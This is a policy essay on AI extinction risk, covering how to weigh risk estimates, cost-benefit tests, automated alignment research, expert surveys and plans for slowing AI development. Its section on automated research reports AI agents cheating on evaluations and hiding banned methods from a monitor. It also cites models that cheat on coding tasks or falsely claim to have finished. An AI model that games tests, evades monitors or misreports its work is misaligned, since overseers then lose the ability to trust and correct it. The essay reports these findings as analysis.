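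Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a track record can't show whose estimates of an AI catastrophe to trust. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart by one common scoring rule, and about a trillion by another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI researchers' estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go into AI research.

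They also object on political grounds that a democratic government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it limits, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't count as one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof.

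Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She argues that everyone who discusses policy makes forecasts anyway, and that using a word like "negligible" only hides the forecast. She also values seeing how forecasts change. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still ruling it out. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but it doesn't help much with extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of wars because wars happen often enough to test forecasters on.

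A reader's comment at AI Snake Oil, as the essay's newsletter was then called, is harder to answer. Aryeh Englander pointed out that the uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asks why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Their essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a principle about government rather than a finding about AI, and someone who thinks inaction could kill them may reasonably reject it.

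Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that nobody should treat 10% as a measurement. That doesn't mean policy can do without a probability, because a Congress that does nothing is acting as though the risk is small, or as though nothing would reduce it.

Another comment on the essay points out that even a perfect forecaster's estimate can mislead, because it already reflects what people will do to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, people would try to deflect it, so an accurate forecast might give a low probability of collision. It would be absurd to cite that low probability as a reason not to deflect the asteroid. AI forecasts have the same problem. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists expected early disasters to bring protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their estimates already factor in such laws, so a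 legislator can't soundly use those estimates to argue against passing the laws.

### The break-even test

Legislators can get further by asking how large the risk would have to be for a particular policy to be worth its cost. Let p be the baseline risk, meaning each person's yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe if the policy does not exist. Let e be the share of that risk the policy removes, V the value of what is at stake, and C the yearly cost per person. The policy pays if

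p × e × V > C

Suppose a policy costs 1% of GDP, or about $900 per American a year, and a life is valued at $10 million. The policy's benefits exceed its cost if it cuts each person's yearly risk of death by more than 0.009 percentage points ($900 divided by $10 million). If the baseline risk is 0.1% a year, the policy has to remove more than 9% of it. The table shows the same calculation for other baseline risks and for a policy that costs a hundredth as much.

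| Baseline risk per year | Share to remove at $900 a person | Share to remove at $9 a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | Cannot pay | 9% |

Hubinger's estimate, spread over ten years, belongs in the top row. The expert panel's 10% under rapid progress comes to roughly 0.13% a year if spread evenly over the rest of the century. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a $900 policy would have to remove about 7% of the risk to be worth its cost, or about a third under slow progress. But the panel's definition starts at a tenth of humanity, and for a catastrophe of that size the required shares would be ten times larger. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.005% a year, at which no policy costing 1% of GDP is worth its cost, even if it removes all of the risk. A $9 policy is worth its cost on all of these estimates of extinction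 if it removes 2% of the risk. The dispute about probabilities therefore matters a great deal for an expensive policy, such as a long halt to AI development, and much less for a cheap one.

So even a low p can justify large spending, but the calculation doesn't identify a policy with a positive e. Since nobody knows e for most proposals, it has to be an average of the possible effects, weighted by their probabilities. A policy with a one-in-ten chance of removing 90% of the risk, and otherwise no effect, has an e of 9%. If it also has a one-in-ten chance of raising the risk by 90%, its e is zero and it isn't worth any spending. If e is negative, a higher p makes the policy worse. A high estimate of p is therefore a reason both to look hard for a remedy and to be careful about adopting the wrong one.

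The other two terms can also be disputed. Valuing each life at $10 million counts only people alive now, and some philosophers would add everyone who might ever be born. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, advise against relying on this, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation and a democratic government can't adopt it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. C also includes the benefits people lose when a policy slows AI down, including medicines. In an earlier model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates. A post extending that model, *The AI Dilemma*, found that the case for taking high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without deploying advanced AI.

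### Jones's estimate of what to spend

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He suggests that a society that did this might consider a similar sacrifice to reduce the risk from AI, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

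In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The risk that remains after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, which Jones sets at 1%, and φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, which he sets at half. He chooses α, the effectiveness of spending, so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The person keeps spending until the last dollar would do only as much good as it would if consumed.

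With these inputs, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in a third of all runs, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

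The break-even test supports much less spending on the same inputs. In the baseline, half of the 1% risk can be removed, and spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, removes half of that. This cuts a person's chance of dying by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The first dollars do more good than the average dollar, but even they return only about 40 cents each. The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The model counts ten years' income as one unit when it adds up what people sacrifice, but it values a life at 180 units, which Jones got by dividing $10 million by a single year's consumption. With consistent units, the baseline would justify no spending, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk over the decade were above about 2.5%. Hubinger would still reach Jones's conclusion, but someone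 who accepts Jones's own 1% would not.

The assumption about effectiveness would be a problem even if the units were right. Jones has no data on what a dollar of safety spending achieves, so he tries a wide range of values. None of them allows spending to backfire, and he always assumes that somebody knows what to buy. He acknowledges that he can't say exactly what the right number is (quoted in Gilson 2026).

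### Unlimited losses and the precautionary principle

Some economists and philosophers argue that the usual way of calculating expected losses fails for catastrophes. The best-known version of this argument is from the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, who wrote about climate change in 2009. His result depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. Suppose a disaster that is ten times worse is 20 times less likely. Then each tenfold increase in harm adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total stays finite. But if the worse disaster is only five times less likely, each increase adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes stay this likely. Weitzman showed that people who have to learn about a danger from limited data can end up with a fat-tailed estimate of it,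 even if the true distribution is not fat-tailed. In his model, they should then be willing to give up almost anything to reduce the danger.

Weitzman recognized that the infinity disappears once there is a maximum loss. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result depends on special assumptions about how bad life becomes as consumption approaches zero. In this kind of calculation, the loss from extinction to people alive now is finite, about 8 billion lives at $10 million each, so V is finite and the break-even test works again. Weitzman's more durable point is that an analyst who leaves out the worst cases because they are unlikely may be leaving out most of the expected loss. That is a good reason not to round a small p down to zero, but it applies equally to pandemics and nuclear war, and nobody can give up almost everything to prevent each of them.

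The precautionary principle is a more familiar way to reach a similar conclusion, but the name covers several different rules. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) describe the extreme form as a ban on any risky activity until someone proves it safe. They reject it because regulation can also do harm, sometimes more than it prevents. The European Union's version weighs the downsides of acting against those of not acting, which makes it close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. This version is difficult to disagree with, but it assumes that a cost-effective measure already exists.

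Another argument for precaution is that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it favors restricting AI, because research will continue in authoritarian countries if democracies hold back, and advanced AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If restricting AI and developing it both risk an infinite loss, the argument gives no reason to choose either.

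Winter and Bullock prefer a different rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually turned out well. But this is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody could have recorded a technology that killed everyone. The historical record would look reassuring whether or not such technologies are possible.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends a method that avoids choosing a probability. Analysts test each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for strategies that work in most of them. With this method, members of Congress who disagree about p might still agree on a strategy. But the analysts would have to work out what the strategy does in each future, which means estimating e hundreds of times instead of once.

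### Waiting for better evidence

Governments have to choose between acting on AI risk now and waiting until the risk is clearer. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Measures adopted early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them too little time to respond.

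Past cases support both acting early and waiting. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point to pandemics. Closing a border works best at the start, when officials know least, and by the time they understand the disease it may have spread too far for a closure to help. Winter and Bullock point to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping and which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete, and they add that such laws are hard to get rid of. Both comparisons could easily fit AI, because its harm might spread quickly and be hard to reverse, and AI might also change so much that today's rules miss the danger.

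*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and co-authors including Narayanan, called for researchers to understand AI's risks better, companies to disclose more, and policymakers to plan in advance which findings should lead to which responses. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied that a high standard of evidence isn't neutral, because AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to release, and because familiar, easily measured harms get studied sooner than new ones. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades asking for more research and benefited from the delay. Casper and his co-authors want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, document risks and report incidents.

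Both groups want companies to disclose more, so they are closer than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete. On cheap measures, Casper's group has the stronger case. A reporting rule that costs a few dollars per person passes the break-even test at almost any p if it helps even slightly. The demand for evidence is more reasonable for an expensive restriction, because whether it passes the test depends on how large the risk is.

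A Congress that waited for an AI disaster to settle the matter would probably still be waiting in 2035. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event does happen, the median expert gives even odds that it will happen by 2035. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 30% chance of such an event by 2035.

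Better evidence would also make it easier for rivals to cooperate. Mengesha describes experiments in which players could avert a shared disaster if together they contributed enough money. When they did not know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Governments and AI companies are in a similar position because none of them knows how capable an AI system could become before control failed. Tests and incident reports might narrow that uncertainty, though they wouldn't show how to make a dangerous system safe.

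## What is known about reducing the risk

A policy passes the break-even test only if it removes some of the risk, and the second half of the claim is that nobody knows of anything that would. People who say there is "no known mitigation" can mean three things. They may mean that nobody has a method for keeping a superintelligence aligned, which seems to be true, or that nothing makes today's AI systems safer, which is false. They may also mean that nothing could delay dangerous systems while researchers look for a solution. Delay is technically easy, since a company can stop training a model whenever it likes, but it is hard to get anyone to do it.

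### Aligning a superintelligence

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the alignment of superintelligence "an important, unsolved research problem" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. AI companies have also said publicly that the problem is still open, but the head of CeSIA says many officials assume that the people building these systems must know how to control them.

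The companies' own plans give the same impression. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports how SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Anthropic promises to develop "an affirmative case" that its models are safe but gives no road map. Google DeepMind says it is researching approaches. OpenAI lists conditions it would want to confirm, such as that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously, but doesn't say how it would measure them. A legislator who copied these passages into a bill would be ordering companies to do research, and Bostrom's four topics left the White House in about the same position in 2016.

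For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on six subjects. On existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. The panel had doubts about two popular lines of research, studying the computations inside a model and reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. It objected that "detection is not prevention", an objection that also applies to the tests Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023.

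Alignment is hard to solve partly because it is hard to test. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI system the opportunity to do enormous harm just to see what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply for the system they are worried about.

A leading proposal is to have AI systems do much of this work. Bowkis and colleagues describe it roughly as follows:

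1. Developers build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they are not secretly pursuing a goal of their own.
2. The agents and human researchers study a slightly more capable successor and estimate the probability that it is not scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, the developers put the successor to work on assessing the next system, and repeat the process up to superintelligence.

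Under this plan, each generation of AI only has to align and assess a slightly more capable successor, so nobody has to know today how to align a superintelligence.

### Fixing known failures in today's systems

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tested a small part of this idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to fix. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), seeking power that a task doesn't call for, reward hacking (scoring well on a measure of the task without doing what the user wanted), and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

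For each failure, a few agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, train a small model for about half an hour, and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results but could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A monitoring model checked their code to enforce these rules.

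Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so it was hard to succeed by concentrating on one easy test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

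The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements mostly held up when another AI system spent several turns trying to provoke the bad behavior. On the seven failures for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 researchers, though experienced, each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

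So researchers can make today's AI systems behave better, but the improvements were far from complete. When the researchers reran the sycophancy experiment to see which parts of their setup mattered, the agents with the full setup closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The models were also much smaller than frontier models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

A second experiment used a much stronger model and came closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet. With only around 2,400 training examples, Sonnet brought the model's score on an automated audit of its behavior to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The comparison overstates what Sonnet achieved, because Sonnet was optimizing for the same audit that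 produced the score, and the early version of Opus had already received some training relevant to alignment.

In the main experiments, the researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to disguise a banned method from the monitor. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, which made the cheating easier to catch.

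### Why the fixes may not carry over

Researchers already knew about all ten failures and could test for them. The approach relies on an agent improving a test score, so it can't address a failure that nobody has noticed yet. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too minor in weak models for anyone to build a test, then become dangerous in stronger ones. Others may appear only when a system works on its own for days, which would make every experiment slow. The researchers also didn't check whether their improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well undergo.

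Companies are not looking very hard for unknown failures either. In SaferAI's assessment, eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for committing to identify new kinds of risk, and the other four scored 10%.

The bigger problem is checking automated research. A person can recognize sycophancy by reading a model's answer, but people can be consistently wrong, without finding out, about whether a collection of experiments shows that a more capable system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think automated research could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if none of the agents is scheming.

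Safety tests can look independent when they aren't. Suppose a company runs five tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a misaligned system. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the tests share a false assumption, such as that the system can't tell when it is being tested, and that this would make all five fail. The chance of missing the problem is then at least 5%, or 5,000 times as high. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training and blind spots.

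Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why correlated mistakes by AI agents would be harder to catch than those made by people. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will also be errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Eventually the research may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

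In most sciences, researchers eventually discover errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did no harm in the meantime. But if developers mistakenly conclude that a dangerous AI system is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the error.

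This argument is only that the plan could fail, but today's agents do give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They suggest that developers could train agents on research tasks that people can check and hope the good habits carry over to tasks that people can't check, or break a hard judgment into pieces small enough to check. Neither approach works well enough yet to rely on.

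Chen and colleagues largely accept this. They chose failures that already had tests partly because automating harder research could be dangerous. Their results show that AI can speed up the part of alignment research that people already know how to grade.

### What experts recommend

Experts agree on many practices that AI companies should adopt. In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, sent 50 proposed practices to 92 specialists in companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report in *New Survey* that a majority of respondents supported all but one of the practices. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a practice and fewer than 5% disagreed.

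The five most popular were:

- assessing a model's risks before releasing it
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning outside audits
- restricting how people can use it after release
- hiring outsiders to attack it and look for weaknesses, known as red teaming

GovAI conducted the survey a few months after GPT-4 was released and chose respondents for their expertise rather than at random. But the survey does show that even then, a shortage of suggestions was not the main obstacle to regulation.

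The survey doesn't show that the suggestions are enough. It asked whether companies should adopt each practice, and a respondent could say yes to one that would remove 1% of the risk or 90%. In the terms of the break-even test, the answers suggest that e is above zero but not how large it is. Nearly every doctor would agree that a patient with an unexplained illness should have blood tests, whether or not the illness has a cure. Four of the five most popular practices are also ways of finding a problem, and only the fifth, restrictions on use, does anything about it.

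Some of the statements also leave out details that a law would need. The seventh most popular was that companies should use "state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques". People who believe those techniques would fail on a superintelligence can still agree with that, since the best available method is better than a worse one. Other statements called for "appropriate" restrictions and "adequate" protection against spies. Schuett and colleagues said later research should work out the details.

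Respondents from AI companies were the most supportive group, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. If people inside the companies wanted these practices in 2023, ignorance is not a very good explanation for companies that still lack them.

### The argument that political will is the bottleneck

In July 2026, the head of CeSIA accepted that nobody knows a robust way to align a superintelligence, but argued that the more urgent problem is that companies and governments don't use the measures they already have. He quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once thought solving misalignment would take some deep insight. Shlegeris now thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would probably deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will adopt.

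One of the essay's examples is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. Screening is relatively cheap, experts have recommended it for years, and the Trump administration's AI plan mentions it, but in July 2026 it was still not mandatory in the United States. It would make it harder for someone to turn an AI system's instructions into a weapon, so there is a known way to mitigate this kind of misuse, although screening would do nothing about misalignment.

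Another example is carelessness. Developers can sometimes catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning, but only if they don't reward the model for reasoning that looks good. Anthropic has acknowledged that it accidentally gave such rewards more than once. More than a year after Anthropic published a method for filtering out dangerous requests and answers, other companies had no ready-made version to install, so each safety team had to build its own.

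The essay also cites SaferAI's scores of 35% for the best company, Anthropic, and 59% for an imaginary company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the industry. SaferAI's own paper gives 34% and 51%, while beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, which reproduces a version of SaferAI's ratings page, gives 35% and 53%. The combined score seems to vary between editions, and 59% may come from another edition. The essay's argument works with any of these figures. By the paper's numbers, the typical company could nearly triple its score by copying its competitors' best practices.

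| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as risk officers and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, such as security and safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

SaferAI graded what the companies had written down, so a company with good habits would score badly if its documents were vague, and detailed promises would earn a high score even if the company broke them. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it has removed a third of the risk. A perfect score would mean matching an ideal that SaferAI drew from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also predate the framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

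With those limits in mind, the table supports the political-will argument best on governance. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Outside checks are similarly lacking, though almost everyone in GovAI's survey wanted independent audits before release. Only two of the frameworks described any outside verification that safeguards work, and both left it to the company's discretion.

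Even the best risk analysis practices combined score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may be failing to use good governance methods that already exist, while good methods for risk analysis might not exist yet. Good measures against loss of control also seem more likely to be missing than unused. The highest company score on them was 30%, and that company's framework mostly described goals.

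Companies have also fallen short of their voluntary promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public record of keeping eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored 83%, so most of the others could presumably have done better.

Some companies reject a practice because they disagree with it. Mistral, a French developer that came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, publishes its models so that customers can run and modify them. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral says that the index penalizes this approach, and that it would also be dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. More political will might determine which side prevails, but it would not resolve the disagreement.

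### Whether known practices reach the extinction risk

An obvious objection to the political-will argument is that the neglected practices may do little to reduce the risk of extinction. A risk officer can cancel a release, and an auditor can discover that a company ignored its own rules, but neither can make a misaligned system safe. A company could adopt every practice in SaferAI's table, gain better documentation and perhaps a little more warning, and still train a superintelligence that nobody can control.

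I think that reply is right about superintelligence and wrong as a reason to neglect the practices.

The automated research plan depends on its first agents being trustworthy, so better testing and training of today's systems would matter even if none of those methods worked directly on a superintelligence. A known practice can also be worth requiring even if it isn't sufficient. An audit costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and by the break-even test a cheap measure needs to remove only a small part of the risk.

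Most of GovAI's 50 practices are ways to find out how bad the problem is. If Congress required all of them, members might reasonably but mistakenly believe they had dealt with it. The head of CeSIA would probably agree that the practices are not a solution, since he says that even a very strong international effort might not be enough. He argues that a hard problem calls for more political will, because governments can use it to buy time.

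### Buying time

Delay is useful only if researchers use the time. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are encouraging because their agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. A year of delay could therefore allow far more work on measurable failures than it once would have. But AI can also speed up the development of more capable systems. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. If they are right, slowing capability research while alignment research continues would become more valuable as automation improves.

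Nobody has measured how much a delay would reduce the risk. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated that a strong international agreement with a slowdown would cut the risk of an AI takeover by more than half, but this is a personal judgment, as are other estimates of AI risk.

Experts were also less enthusiastic about slowing down than about testing. In GovAI's survey, pausing training after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities ranked 16th of the 50 practices. Only gradually increasing the computing power behind the largest models ranked 41st. Not releasing models much more capable than existing ones ranked 49th, and 16% of respondents opposed it, the most for any practice. Still, more respondents supported than opposed each of these measures.

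The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approach a danger threshold. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Anthropic explained at length why it removed its promise to pause even if competitors don't, while some companies explained less when they changed their frameworks.

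In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Each wanted other leading companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time and on terms everyone could verify. None of them said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

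## Why people who fear the risk disagree about which policies help

Experts largely agree on what a careful AI company should do, but much less on what a government should do, even when they are equally worried. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that it was hard to know which "intermediate goals", such as policy goals, would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For many policies, people who have studied the risk for years can't say whether the effect would be good or bad, let alone how large it would be.

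Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether a policy would lower the risk or raise it. Foresters face a mild form of it when they burn undergrowth to prevent wildfires, since the burn may start one. AI policy is especially prone to it because many proposals work by changing what rivals do. A company that tests its own model before release has little effect on what its competitors do, which may be why so few people in GovAI's survey objected to testing. But when a government restricts a technology, other companies and countries respond, and their response can outweigh the direct benefit.

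### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

By April 2023, Muehlhauser had found some goals that he thought would probably help. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, proposed that the United States should:

- require security features on the most advanced chips, track those chips and license large clusters of them, and make sure that someone can shut a cluster down quickly
- license the development of frontier models, control their export, and require strong protection against theft and safety tests that include an independent audit
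- fund particular kinds of alignment research, and research on defending computer systems
- let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, make them report certain incidents, and clarify when they are liable for harm

He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that they could do more harm than good even if he was right about the danger. As far as he knew, none was ready for a government to implement. He gave little of his reasoning and said that the post shouldn't convince anyone. He was on Anthropic's board at the time, though without shares or pay.

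He thinks even paying for safety research could backfire. If the government defined the research too loosely, the money could advance AI's capabilities more than the methods for controlling them.

He was more explicit about not knowing whether a policy would help or harm when he discussed the policies he had left out. A year earlier he had weakly favored subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. By 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, because they would probably bring dangerous AI sooner, though he said more analysis could change his mind again. He thought admitting more skilled immigrants might be different, since it moves talent between countries instead of creating it, but he wasn't sure, because the same people might advance AI faster in America than at home.

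The economist Tyler Cowen had no objection to some of Muehlhauser's ideas if regulators applied them loosely. He pointed out that new iPhones need regulatory consent too, and that hasn't held them back much. But he thought that security features on chips amounted to a "complete surveillance society" for computers and would drive a lot of activity underground. He opposed making developers liable for a general-purpose technology, and he complained that nobody had modeled the fears behind the proposals. He also asked why Muehlhauser wanted so many regulations but left alone the government subsidies that speed AI up.

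Muehlhauser's doubts about new subsidies partly answer that last question, though he didn't propose cutting existing ones. People who share his fears should worry about activity going underground, because if a rule leads developers to hide dangerous training runs, officials will know less than before.

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a survey on the problem. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance and the long-term future, and 107 replied. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked them how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals. It also asked for their estimates of the risk and of when transformative AI would arrive, and for their "theory of victory", meaning their overall plan for how humanity could get through the development of such AI. Rethink Priorities shares the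 results on request, under a policy that limits what readers may pass on. The survey may well have helped funders, but it gave legislators no public finding about which goals experts support.

### Plans A to D

People who want different policies often have different overall plans in mind. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an essay by Nick Marsh, describes four plans that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used in its internal discussions. Marsh was a visiting fellow at the research center Constellation and had worked closely with the group. The group wrote in its introduction to the essay that most of its staff tentatively agreed with his views.

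| Plan | Who slows down | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States, China and other parties to a deal | An international agreement slows AI development, and each side can check that the others are complying |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | America builds a lead of at least a year, if necessary by sabotaging rivals, then spends the lead on automated alignment research |
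| C | One or more leading companies | Companies that are somewhat concerned about alignment gather as much computing power as they can, to buy time for safety work later |
| D | Nobody | Companies race to superintelligence, and a handful of employees at the leading company work on the risks |

Marsh considers Plan A by far the best. He seems to think it carries at most half the existential risk of Plan B, though his wording is "at least half as likely". His main objection to Plan B is that a race between governments has no good ending. America could use advanced AI to impose its will on the rest of the world, or hand control to systems that might be misaligned. China could see either coming and go to war. The two countries could still make a deal late in the race, but by then each would have spent years building chips in secret, which would make a deal harder to verify.

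He also thinks Plan A is the least likely of the four, and that C or D is the most likely. Much of the uncertainty about whether policies help or harm arises because a policy can make a race safer while making an agreement less likely. Whether such a policy is worth having depends on how likely the agreement was without it.

He is entirely comfortable with only two of his proposals, a temporary joint committee of Congress on AGI and a chip policy that would help countries verify a deal. The chip policy includes a registry of AI chips, as well as equipment that limits a data center to running approved models. He likes both proposals because they seem useful, or at least harmless, under all four plans. He concedes that more AI expertise in the federal government could lead to bad regulation or help a president take control of the industry, but he thinks the benefits are larger.

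He was unsure about five policies that other people had recommended.

| Policy | How it could lower the risk | How it could raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers secure enough to keep out foreign spies | Rivals can't steal dangerous models | Outsiders see less of what companies are doing, and companies that don't fear theft have more reason to push ahead |
| Preparing to sabotage rival data centers | America gains a lead that it could use to press for a deal | Rivals trust America less, protect their data centers better, or attack first |
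| Export controls on AI chips | China has less computing power if AGI arrives soon | China smuggles chips, which makes a deal harder to verify, and builds its own chip industry |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | China takes longer to make its own chips | China develops its own equipment industry faster |
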